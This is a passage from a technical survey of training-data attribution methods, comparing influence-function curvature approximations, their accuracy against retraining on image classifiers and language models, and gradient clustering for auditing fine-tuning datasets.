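LDS is more precise, but it does not measure whether the estimated size of an effect is right. It rewards scores whose sums come out in the right order, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. Each sum also covers half the dataset, while someone reading an audit looks at perhaps the top twenty documents for a query, which may contribute little to that sum.

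### What the damped formula estimates

Bae and colleagues responded differently to the fragility result, by splitting the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from scratch, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters. Second, damping holds the parameters near their old values. Third, if the model had not converged, further training changes it for reasons unrelated to the missing example. The other two parts are errors in the estimate itself, because the formula is a linear approximation and a solver computes its inverse only roughly. Across tasks ranging from regression to language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

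They therefore proposed another reference, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the final parameters, converged or not, and $u_i(\theta)$ the model's outputs on training example $i$. The PBRF for removing $z$ is

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(u_i(\theta),u_i(\theta^s)\big)-\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

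with $\epsilon=1/n$. Here $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence of the loss, which is the loss minus its straight-line approximation at the old outputs:

$$D_i(u,u^s)=\ell_i(u)-\ell_i(u^s)-\nabla\ell_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s).$$

The first term is zero when the model's outputs have not changed and grows as they move away from their original values. For the usual losses, minimising it amounts to training the model on its own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term pushes the loss on $z$ up, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. So the PBRF describes how the model would change if its loss on $z$ increased while its other predictions changed as little as possible.

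For a small parameter change $\Delta$, the average divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\Delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and the loss on $z$ changes by about $g_z^\top\Delta$. Minimising $\tfrac12\Delta^\top(G+\lambda I)\Delta-\epsilon\,g_z^\top\Delta$ gives $\Delta=\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$, which is the damped response used in the influence formula.

In tests on handwritten digits, influence scores agreed with the PBRF far better than with either kind of retraining:

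| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These rank correlations are based on only 20 removed examples, so the smaller ones are hard to distinguish from zero. The results in the right-hand column are also less impressive than they look, because the formula approximates the PBRF and should agree with it. A developer who wants to know what the model would have been like without certain documents still needs a retraining test. For the narrower question of which examples support a behaviour in the current model, the PBRF is arguably the better reference, because the effects of further training no longer confound the comparison.

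### Making the matrix worse one step at a time

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more faithful curvature matrix gives a higher LDS. They used 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, 1,617 for training and 179 as queries, and networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They varied the length of training, the number of layers and the number of units per layer. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained on each half with 50 seeds, for a total of 5,000 retrainings.

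They then moved from the Hessian to K-FAC in four steps. The first drops the curvature of the network, leaving the Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN), and the second drops the links between layers. The third restricts the eigenvectors to the form EK-FAC can represent, and the fourth replaces EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues with K-FAC's products. To compare each matrix $\hat H$ with the Hessian $H$, they applied $\hat H^{-1}$ to a training gradient, applied $H$ to the result, and measured the distance from the original gradient. This distance would be zero for a perfect approximation.

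The Hessian usually ranked first on both LDS and matrix error, closely followed by the GGN, then the GGN without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The differences in LDS narrowed as training approached convergence and widened in deeper networks.

The table below shows how much each of the four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the total decline. The first number in each cell is the step's percentage of the added matrix error, and the second is its percentage of the lost LDS.

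| Setting | Hessian to GGN | Dropping links between layers | To EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 1 layer, 100 epochs | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
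| 1 layer, 32 units wide | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1 layer, 64 units wide | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1 layer, 128 units wide | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

The first five networks are 16 units wide, and the last three trained for 100 epochs. Hong and colleagues report the LDS changes as negative numbers for training length and depth but as positive ones for width. They describe the same ordering of methods in all three cases, so the signs presumably differ only by convention. The table here shows every loss in LDS as a positive number.

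The −2 is an exception to the ordering because, after 10 epochs, EK-FAC predicted retraining slightly better than the more exact matrix it approximates. Two other cells go against the finding that K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the matrix error. After 1,000 epochs, and in the network 64 units wide, the step to EK-FAC added more than the eigenvalues did.

Matrix error is a poor guide to lost accuracy. Early in training, dropping the network's own curvature caused only 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the lost LDS. In their summary, Hong and colleagues name the eigenvalue mismatch as the main source of both, but it was the largest source of lost LDS in only two of the eight settings. In several settings, dropping the links between layers lowered LDS more, and improving the eigenvalues cannot correct that loss.

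All of these are shares of a total drop in LDS and don't show how large that drop was, so they can't by themselves justify the extra computation for a better matrix.

The method of inversion may matter too. Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse instead of damping. It ignores every direction whose eigenvalue is smaller than 0.0001 in size and inverts the rest in full, so a direction with eigenvalue 0.00011 gets a weight of about 9,000 and one with eigenvalue 0.00009 gets zero. They chose this because using the same damping constant for every matrix would have affected the matrices unequally. But nearly everyone who applies influence functions to large models uses damping, and they did not test whether the ordering holds with it. They also did not test transformers. The experiment is good evidence that less approximation usually helps in small classifiers, but it left out raw gradient similarity,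 so it doesn't show how much better a rough correction is than none.

### Solving the equation more exactly

ASTRA, the solver that starts from EK-FAC and then corrects the answer, allows a cleaner test on larger models. The model and damping are the same with and without the corrections, so any change in LDS comes from solving the equation better. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports such tests on tabular data, images and GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The reference values for GPT-2 alone required 1,000 fine-tuned models.

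ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, reaching around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the scores from several independently trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest improvement was on ResNet-9, an image classifier built from convolutional layers, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with averaged ASTRA scores. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, so one would expect a better solver to help most there, though some of the improvement may come from the averaging.

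Averaging over models helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. The researchers attribute this to a bottleneck that differs between settings. In some, the inverse is too inaccurate for anything else to matter. In others, the inverse is good enough, and the score is limited by the assumption that training has a single possible outcome, which averaging relaxes.

These results are also relevant to the debate over whether influence functions are fragile. In several earlier comparisons that used LiSSA to compute the inverse, influence functions did poorly, sometimes worse than raw dot products. LiSSA converges slowly, so some of the failures blamed on influence functions probably happened because it was stopped too early. Bae and colleagues also traced one apparent advantage of LiSSA over a rival solver to software that gave the two solvers different damping constants.

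Influence can be estimated without an explicit curvature matrix. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, add random noise to the parameters, let them move around near their trained values, and record how the losses on a training example and a query vary together. The parameters move further in directions with low curvature, so those directions count for more, as they do after multiplying by $H^{-1}$. To first order, the result equals the damped influence score. Kreer and colleagues report that their method matches the best classical approximations at predicting retraining, and that for an image classifier it picked the same training images as EK-FAC or similar ones. The method has errors too, because it is hard to sample properly from the neighbourhood of a large network's parameters, but they differ from those of a layer-by-layer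 matrix, which makes the agreement reassuring.

### Language models

Two software libraries published accuracy tests on language models in 2026, and both include methods that follow the training run. MAGIC differentiates the query loss through every training step, which gives the exact effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. SOURCE approximates this by dividing the run into a few segments and treating gradients and curvature as constant within each.

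Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets and computed the LDS for 50 queries:

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

An LDS of 0.257 means that, given two random subsets and assuming roughly normal distributions, EK-FAC would pick the one that leads to a higher query loss about 59% of the time. The figure is 56% for TrackStar and 94% for MAGIC. MAGIC's near-perfect result also shows that the retraining outcomes were predictable, so noise can't explain the low scores further down.

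EK-FAC's lead over TrackStar can't be attributed to a better curvature matrix alone, because the methods also differed in other ways. TrackStar compressed the gradients of each weight matrix to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used them whole. TrackStar also used unit normalisation, which suits this test poorly because LDS depends on sums of effect sizes.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) return to removing one example at a time, but use trajectory-specific leave-one-out retraining to eliminate randomness between runs. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion) and OLMo-3-7B (7 billion) for 16 steps on 512 short passages. They then replayed each model's run 50 times from the same starting parameters, with the same passages in the same order, each time leaving one passage out of its batch. For each of 64 validation passages, they compared the resulting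 loss changes with the influence scores.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

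The numbers are average rank correlations, and a dash means the method did not fit on the hardware. AdamW-influence, from *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tracks an example's effect through the later training steps, including its effect on AdamW's running averages of past gradients. AdamW is the usual optimiser for language models.

EK-FAC scores 0.66 on GPT-2 here and 0.26 in Quirke and colleagues' test, but the first score is for a single omission in one short, fixed run, while the second is for random subsets of the data. Comparisons within a column are safer, though small differences there still mean little. For example, Bergson's version of EK-FAC scored 0.681 on GPT-2 and Liu and colleagues' own version scored 0.664, a difference due only to the software.

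The evidence that a better curvature matrix gives more accurate influence scores is mixed. EK-FAC clearly beats TrackStar on the two smaller models, but on OLMo the gap shrinks to 0.028, and compressed EK-FAC scores below TrackStar. On GPT-2, compressing the gradients doesn't seem to have made EK-FAC less accurate. Sindlinger and colleagues, working with models of similar size, dropped EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction because in their experience it didn't clearly improve attribution over K-FAC.

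Information about the training run helped much more. On OLMo, AdamW-influence with 8,192 entries per layer reached 0.633 in under three minutes, while full EK-FAC reached 0.402 in nearly an hour. But AdamW-influence requires a record of the training run. Outsiders have only the final parameters of most open-weight models, so they can record a run only when they do the fine-tuning themselves. Otherwise, a single-checkpoint method such as EK-FAC may be the best available to them.

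### Corrected scores against raw gradients

Neither library's accuracy table includes raw gradient similarity, so neither says how much correcting for curvature adds in the first place.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, compare EK-FAC with the raw dot product, which leaves out the curvature. They trained a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed and ranked 500 training examples for each of ten queries. Their reference was a set of influence scores computed with a slower and more exact solver. EK-FAC's ranking had a correlation of 0.612 with this reference, and the raw dot product's had 0.219. After about an hour of preparation, EK-FAC was also slightly faster per query. The result shows that leaving out the curvature gives scores far from the formula's answer, but not that the formula's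 answer matches the effect of retraining.

The ASTRA experiments fill part of this gap by comparing influence scores with real retraining. TracIn, which adds up raw dot products from several points during training, had a lower LDS than ASTRA. The same paper also tracks LDS while the plain solver runs. The solver starts from the query gradient, so its first scores are the raw dot products, and LDS rose substantially as the solver progressed into the low-curvature directions. The curvature correction therefore helps, at least for small image classifiers.

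There is a theoretical reason to expect less of a gain after short training runs. Suppose that plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ runs for $T$ steps, and that gradients and curvature stay constant. Changing an example's weight then moves the parameters along a direction with curvature $c$ in proportion to the example's gradient times

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta c)^T}{c}.$$

For long training this approaches $1/c$, the factor in the influence formula, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit that allows for random batches and non-convex losses. For short training it is close to $\eta T$ in every low-curvature direction, so these directions are weighted equally, as they are in a raw dot product. With $\eta=0.01$ and $T=100$, a direction with curvature 100 gets 0.01, which matches the formula. A direction with curvature 0.01 gets about 1, whereas the undamped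 formula would give it 100, because training hasn't had time to move that far.

Damping caps the weight of such directions, which is one reason a damped score can be more accurate than one computed with an exact inverse. But a very large damping constant makes every direction count equally again, which removes the benefit of the correction. Bao and colleagues found that the gap between corrected and raw scores became small at their highest damping setting. Liu and colleagues' 16-step runs may also be short enough for raw gradients to do fairly well, but the formula above isn't enough to tell, because AdamW rescales its steps.

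In tests so far, correcting for curvature has made influence scores more accurate in small networks trained for a long time, sometimes by a large margin. Refining the correction further has helped a lot where the version that takes less compute suits the architecture poorly, as with convolutional layers, but the gains have been small or inconsistent in the language models tested. No published retraining test among these comparisons has measured EK-FAC against the raw dot product in billion-parameter models.

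None of these tests measures whether a person can interpret the resulting ranking. LDS would be just as high if the most influential examples had nothing visible in common. Sindlinger and colleagues describe such a case from concurrent work by Dai and colleagues on how language models learn 15 grammatical patterns. Dai and colleagues used filters to find the training sentences that contained each pattern, then took the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched. Removing those hurt the model's grammar more than removing the same number at random, even though someone looking for the pattern in them would not have found it.

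## Why dividing by curvature can weaken or reveal semantic groups

The worry that correcting for curvature makes an audit harder to read rests on a short argument:

1. What the members of a group share lies along high-curvature directions, because many examples use those directions.
2. Multiplying by the inverse curvature matrix shrinks high-curvature directions the most.
3. Low-curvature directions hold what is peculiar to single examples.
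4. Therefore the correction weakens what a group shares and strengthens what sets its members apart.

The second step follows from the formula for the influence score. The first and third are claims about trained networks, and researchers have tested versions of both, mostly in studies of training or memorisation rather than attribution.

### Classes and the steepest directions

The Hessian of an image classifier usually has a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest, often as many as there are classes. They come from the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, so they remain when practitioners drop the term containing the network's second derivatives. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2019) traced these eigenvalues to the classes themselves.

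In its Fisher form, the Gauss–Newton matrix is a weighted sum over every image and every possible label:

$$G=\sum_{i,c,c'}w_{i,c,c'}\;g_{i,c,c'}\,g_{i,c,c'}^\top.$$

Here $g_{i,c,c'}$ is the gradient that image $i$ of class $c$ would have if its label were $c'$, and its weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives to $c'$. In a classifier with ten classes, one of them cats, the class mean for cats is the average of these gradients over all cat pictures and all wrong labels. Nine more specific averages, such as the one for cats labelled as dogs, lie around the class mean, and the gradients of individual pictures lie around each of those nine.

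In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), Papyan subtracts one part of the matrix at a time and checks which eigenvalues disappear. Subtracting the class averages removes the largest eigenvalues, one for each class. Subtracting the more specific averages removes a cluster of roughly $C^2$ smaller eigenvalues, where $C$ is the number of classes. The main bulk comes from variation among individual images. So the steepest directions in these networks correspond to what members of a class have in common, which the argument depends on.

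The earlier paper found this structure across three architectures, three small image datasets and 20 sample sizes, and saw similar clusters in two networks trained on ImageNet. Early in the ImageNet runs, would-be gradients clustered by the wrong label, so cats labelled as dogs lay near horses labelled as dogs. They switched to clustering by true class after about 10 epochs in one network and 18 in the other. A curvature matrix from an early checkpoint may therefore contain different groups from one computed at the end of training.

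Influence scores use real gradients, however, and the class means average over labels that the images don't have. An identity connects the two. For any one image, the would-be gradients sum to zero when each is weighted by the model's probability for that label, so the real gradient is

$$g_{i,c,c}=-\frac{1}{p_c}\sum_{c'\neq c}p_{c'}\,g_{i,c,c'},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the true class. If an image's would-be gradients lie close to its class mean, its real gradient points almost directly away from that mean. Two cat pictures then have real gradients that agree along a steep direction, and dividing by curvature shrinks exactly that agreement. The real gradient may be very short, though. At $p_c=0.99$ it has only about 1% of the length of the class mean.

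It is less clear that topics and task types behave like classes, because a language model's classes are the tokens it can predict, and a topic is not an output. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) offers some support from a language model. It computes the eigenvectors of a matrix of gradient similarities between short story extracts, and lists the extracts that score highest on each. The extracts in one list stop just before an infinitive verb, as in "Max started to". But the paper chose these eigenvectors for being especially readable, so they don't show how often a steep direction matches a group a person would recognise.

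Some of what lies in the steepest directions may not be useful for anything. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly within a top subspace of the Hessian, with as many dimensions as there are classes. Yet *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) describes later experiments where steps confined to such a subspace did not reliably lower the loss, while steps that left it out often did. *DOME* (2025) removes the strongest directions among individual images' gradients at every training step. On two image datasets, training was no slower and final accuracy was slightly higher. These results are compatible with Papyan's, because gradients of different classes can be large along these directions and still cancel in the average. But a direction can be steep and still contain nothing useful to someone reading an audit.

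### What lies in the flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied the directions of highest and lowest curvature in vision transformers and in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They computed K-FAC matrices for the multilayer perceptron layers, using about 20 million tokens for the language model, and ranked the resulting directions by curvature. They compared training text that the language model could reproduce word for word with ordinary text.

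Their activation ratio is how strongly the activations entering a layer line up with a given band of directions on one kind of text, divided by the same figure for the other kind. In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the directions had 23% higher activation on memorised text, and the steepest tenth had 26% higher activation on ordinary text. The contrast was sharper in a vision transformer trained with random labels on 10% of its images, which it could fit only by memorising them. In that model's last layer, the steepest tenth had more than twice as much activation on normally labelled images as on randomly labelled ones.

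The language-model figures show a difference of degree, and much ordinary text still activates the flat directions. The ratios cover only the activations entering a layer, while an influence score also depends on output gradients.

Earlier research, which measured the loss on one example at a time, associated memorised examples with sharp curvature. K-FAC can place them in flat directions because it averages curvature over a dataset. Suppose that each of 100,000 memorised sentences has a curvature of 1,000 along a private direction and none along the other sentences' private directions. The average curvature along each private direction is then 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. A shared direction, along which every sentence has a curvature of 1, has an average of 1. The private direction is therefore a hundred times flatter than the shared one for the dataset, although it is a thousand times sharper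 for its own sentence.

More generally, the average curvature along a direction is the share of examples that use it multiplied by the typical curvature for those examples. A flat direction may therefore belong to a single example or to a small group of examples.

Merullo and colleagues then removed the flat directions and tested what the model could still do. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the steepest directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the parts of the weights that lay along the others. Exact recitation of memorised training text fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other abilities depended heavily on the task:

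| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning step by step, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It retained common kinds of facts best. Accuracy on questions like what a country's largest city is barely changed, while accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

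For general skills, these results fit the claim that shared structure lies in steep directions. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same idea when it confines edits of a language model to low-curvature directions to preserve the model's other abilities. But the results go against the claim that flat directions hold only what is peculiar to single examples, because arithmetic and recalling facts about companies are groups that almost anyone would recognise. If the gradients for these tasks also lean towards the flat directions, correcting for curvature would strengthen these groups relative to logical reasoning. Merullo and colleagues did not measure those gradients, and say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend on flat directions. One possibility is that these directions contain precise mechanisms that few inputs need.

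*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) gives another reason to expect curvature to follow frequency in language. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, and the paper shows that this imbalance makes gradient and curvature sizes rise and fall together across blocks of parameters. Directions related to rare words would then tend to have low curvature, even when many documents share those directions.

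### A constructed example

The following model illustrates how much the correction can change a group, but it does not describe any real network. It has ten groups of equal size, and each example's gradient has 1,000 components. All members of a group share a signal, which is a vector of length 10, and the ten groups' signals are perpendicular to each other. Each example also has its own random noise, with a variance of 0.1 in each of the 1,000 directions.

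Take the curvature matrix to be the average of $gg^\top$ over a very large number of examples. One example in ten has a squared signal of 100 along a given group's direction, so the curvature there is $0.1\times100+0.1=10.1$. In the other 990 directions it is 0.1. The score between two examples $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{score}(a,b)=\sum_{j}\frac{a_j\,b_j}{c_j+\lambda},$$

where $c_j$ is the curvature along direction $j$ and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. For the raw dot product, replace the denominator with 1.

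Separation here is the mean score between pairs of examples from the same group, divided by the standard deviation of the scores between examples from different groups. A high value means that members of a group stand out from examples outside it.

For raw dot products, scores within a group average $10\times10=100$. Scores between groups average zero, with a variance of 30. The noise in $a$ along $b$'s signal contributes 10, the noise in $b$ along $a$'s signal contributes 10, and the product of the two noises, summed over 1,000 directions, contributes another 10. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, so the separation is about 18.

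With the full inverse, the mean score within a group falls to $100/10.1=9.9$. Each of the 990 flat directions adds a variance of about 1, because dividing by 0.1 amplifies its faint noise. The standard deviation rises to about 31 and the separation falls to 0.3, so a pair from the same group outscores a pair from different groups only about 59% of the time.

| Score | Mean within a group | Standard deviation between groups | Separation |
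|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 100 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Full inverse | 9.9 | 31 | 0.3 |
| Inverse with damping 5 | 6.6 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

A damping constant of 5 restores most of the separation. It raises the denominator from 10.1 to 15.1 for a group direction, but from 0.1 to 5.1 for a flat one. This works well because 5 lies between the two levels of curvature, but a real network doesn't have two distinct levels. Rosser, who claims that the correction brings out semantic structure, avoids much of the amplified noise differently, by keeping only the 50 leading eigenvectors in each trained matrix before rescaling.

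The private part of each gradient is "noise" to someone looking for groups, but someone looking for the one document that a model has memorised needs it. Suppose the query's gradient is identical to that of one training example. The raw dot product gives that example a score of about 200 and each other member of its group about 100. With the full inverse, the example scores about 1,000 and the other members about 10. The correction makes the exact source much easier to pick out, although it nearly erases the group.

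The model also assumed far more examples than directions. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, prove what happens otherwise, for a network's inputs rather than its gradients. Whitening rescales a dataset so that it varies equally in every direction in which it varies at all. If there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening makes every pair of different examples perpendicular, and all information about which ones were similar disappears. The same algebra applies to gradients. Place $n$ linearly independent training gradients in the columns of a matrix $X$, and use their own average $XX^\top/n$ as the curvature matrix, without damping. The table of all corrected scores between training examples is then

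$$X^\top\Big(\tfrac1n XX^\top\Big)^{+}X=nI,$$

where the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse. Each example has a score of $n$ with itself and zero with every other, however alike the two may be.

Fine-tuning usually involves far fewer examples than parameters. Rosser, for instance, had 5,000 examples and 2.2 million trainable parameters. Damping, sampled labels and the approximations in K-FAC keep practical influence scores away from this extreme. Wadia and colleagues found that, in their setting, regularised second-order training lost less information than the pure version and sometimes generalised better than ordinary training.

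### Groups beneath a stronger direction

In the constructed model so far, the groups are the strongest pattern in the data. We now add one direction unrelated to the groups. Every example has a component of squared size 2,000 along this direction, with a random sign. The direction might represent a layout that half of the documents in every group use.

| Score | Separation before | Separation after |
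|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 18 | 0.05 |
| Full inverse | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Inverse with damping 5 | 9.7 | 5.5 |

The new direction adds either 2,000 or −2,000 to every raw score, far more than the 100 points that two members of a group get from their shared signal. But the direction's curvature is also about 2,000, so the corrected scores change by only about 1, up or down. With the full inverse, this change is negligible compared with the existing noise. With damping, the group's 6.6 points still stand out. The methods therefore rank differently, even though the groups have not changed.

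Measured by separation, the raw dot product looks somewhat worse here than it might to a reader. For any query, the half of the group that shares its sign scores about 2,100 and ranks first. The other half scores about −1,900, below nearly half of the examples in the other groups. The reader would therefore see a list that looks consistent but is missing half the group. If the component varied in size as well as sign, even the first half would be hard to find.

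The size of a group also affects how much the correction weakens it. We can add a small group, one example in a thousand, to the model without the extra direction, and give it a signal as long as the others'. The curvature along its direction is only $0.001\times100+0.1=0.2$, so the full inverse gives pairs of its members a mean score of 500, compared with 9.9 in the large groups. Its separation falls only from 18 to about 14, and with a damping constant of 5 it rises to about 22. Without damping, the mean score within a group cannot exceed one divided by the group's share of the data, however strong its signal. In this model the correction therefore weakens common groups more than rare ones, and a rare group may not be weakened at all.

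A parallel result about training shows that this dependence on where the signal lies is not just a product of made-up numbers. Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, multiply the gradients of a network's first layer by the covariance matrix of its inputs raised to a power $p$. An input direction with variance $v$ then contributes to the similarity between examples in proportion to

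$$v^{\,p+1}.$$

Ordinary gradient descent corresponds to $p=0$, which gives high-variance directions the most weight, while $p=-1$ gives every direction equal weight. If we replace inputs with training gradients and covariance with the average of $gg^\top$ over those gradients, $p=0$ becomes the raw dot product and $p=-1$ becomes the full inverse.

Yoshida and Nitanda trained small networks on 200 noisy examples with ten input dimensions. Larger values of $p$ gave lower test error when the target depended only on the highest-variance direction, and smaller values did better when it depended only on the lowest-variance direction. Replying to Wadia and colleagues, they argue from these results that whitening mainly discards information about how strong each direction is, and that this information is misleading when the signal lies in a weak direction.

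A further test used handwritten digits with a faint noise pattern specific to each class, so that a network could learn to recognise either the digit or the noise. Both cues worked on ordinary held-out images, and every optimiser tested reached nearly perfect accuracy there, so this accuracy did not show which cue a network had learned. When the noise was made misleading, methods that favour high-variance directions did best and second-order methods such as K-FAC did worst, but the order reversed when the digit was made misleading instead.

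These experiments concern what a network learns, not which training examples an audit retrieves, so they are only indirect evidence, by analogy. The same explanation could still account for part of the conflict between Hanawa and colleagues' results and those of Sindlinger and colleagues. Based on Papyan's findings, the class labels Hanawa and colleagues used would lie in the steepest directions, where raw cosines do well. The grammatical patterns and facts Sindlinger and colleagues studied may well be hidden by stronger signals. Confirming this would require measuring which directions carry each kind of signal in the models the two groups tested.

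This has occurred in at least one practical use of attribution. When Chang and colleagues traced facts, the strong irrelevant direction came from the template that the queries shared. Their query-based correction reduced the weight of roughly the top 1,000 of 65,536 components. The queries' matrix alone gave too much weight to components that were rare in the task, so they mixed it with the matrix from the training data. Mixing limits the correction much as damping does.

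This method depends on knowing the task beforehand. Chang and colleagues describe it as choosing which semantic dimensions to give less weight. They chose the structure of the question rather than the fact it asks about. Someone who wanted to know where the model learned to answer questions of that form would need to keep the components that Chang and colleagues suppressed.

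## Clustering training examples by their gradients

Computing an influence score requires a query, so an audit based on influence scores covers only the behaviours that someone thought to check. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has taught a model to answer incomplete requests by asking for the missing text. If nobody suspects this and writes a query for it, the examples responsible go unnoticed among thousands of others. Grouping the training examples by their gradients requires no query. An auditor sorts the dataset into sets of examples whose gradients point in similar directions, reads a few from each set, and may find a behaviour that nobody suspected. One grouping also covers many behaviours, whereas scoring $N$ documents for $Q$ queries takes $Q\times N$ comparisons.

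Clustering training examples by their gradients works only if a person can tell what the members of a group have in common. Much of the research so far has used raw gradients, with no correction for curvature.

### Groups in raw gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to break a language model's abilities into separate skills, such as recalling a fact or running a simple algorithm. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal mechanisms for two predictions, the loss gradients of those predictions should overlap.

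They took 10,000 tokens of held-out text that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters besides its embeddings, predicted correctly with a probability above about 90%. They skipped many tokens that the model could simply have copied from earlier in the text. For each remaining token they computed the gradient, leaving out the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back, and scaled it to length one. The dot products of all pairs form a table of cosines $C$, which they converted into angular similarities:

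$$1-\frac{\arccos C_{ij}}{\pi}.$$

The similarity between two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Spectral clustering then divided the tokens into 400 clusters by treating the similarities as links in a network and looking for tightly linked sets.

Most clusters consisted of predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. One cluster instead contained places where the next token continued a numerical sequence, although the tokens were different numbers. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contained commas after phrases such as "One day".

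The form of the gradient helps to explain why predictions of the same token end up together. A linear layer's gradient is $\delta a^\top$, the output gradient times the input activation, so the dot product of two such gradients is

$$(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)\,(a_1\cdot a_2).$$

At the final layer, $\delta$ is the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Examples with similar labels and predictions therefore tend to fall into the same group, as Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*. The cosine between the $\delta$ vectors of two correct predictions is at least one half when the predicted token is the same, and usually close to zero when it differs. Michaud and colleagues left out the final layer, but the output gradients of earlier layers come from the same errors passed back through the network, so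 some of this tendency presumably remains.

In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) clustered gradients from a model with 360 million parameters on four tasks to measure how strongly the gradients group by predicted answer. The 16 most central examples all had the same predicted answer in 100% of clusters for sentiment, 99.9% for ten question topics, 96.9% for 151 user intents and 75.5% for trivia questions.

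Their alternative decomposes each example's own Fisher matrix, which includes gradients for all the answers the model might give, and lets an example belong to several groups. On the topic task, only 35.7% of the groups had a single predicted answer. When Matena and Raffel kept the new decomposition but used only the gradient for the predicted answer, that share went back up to 94.7%. Much of the narrowing to a single answer therefore comes from the gradient itself, not the clustering algorithm. One group from the full method contained questions about losing weight quickly. Human raters saw a common theme in 78% of the topic groups and 90% of the trivia groups, compared with 3% and 1% of random sets.

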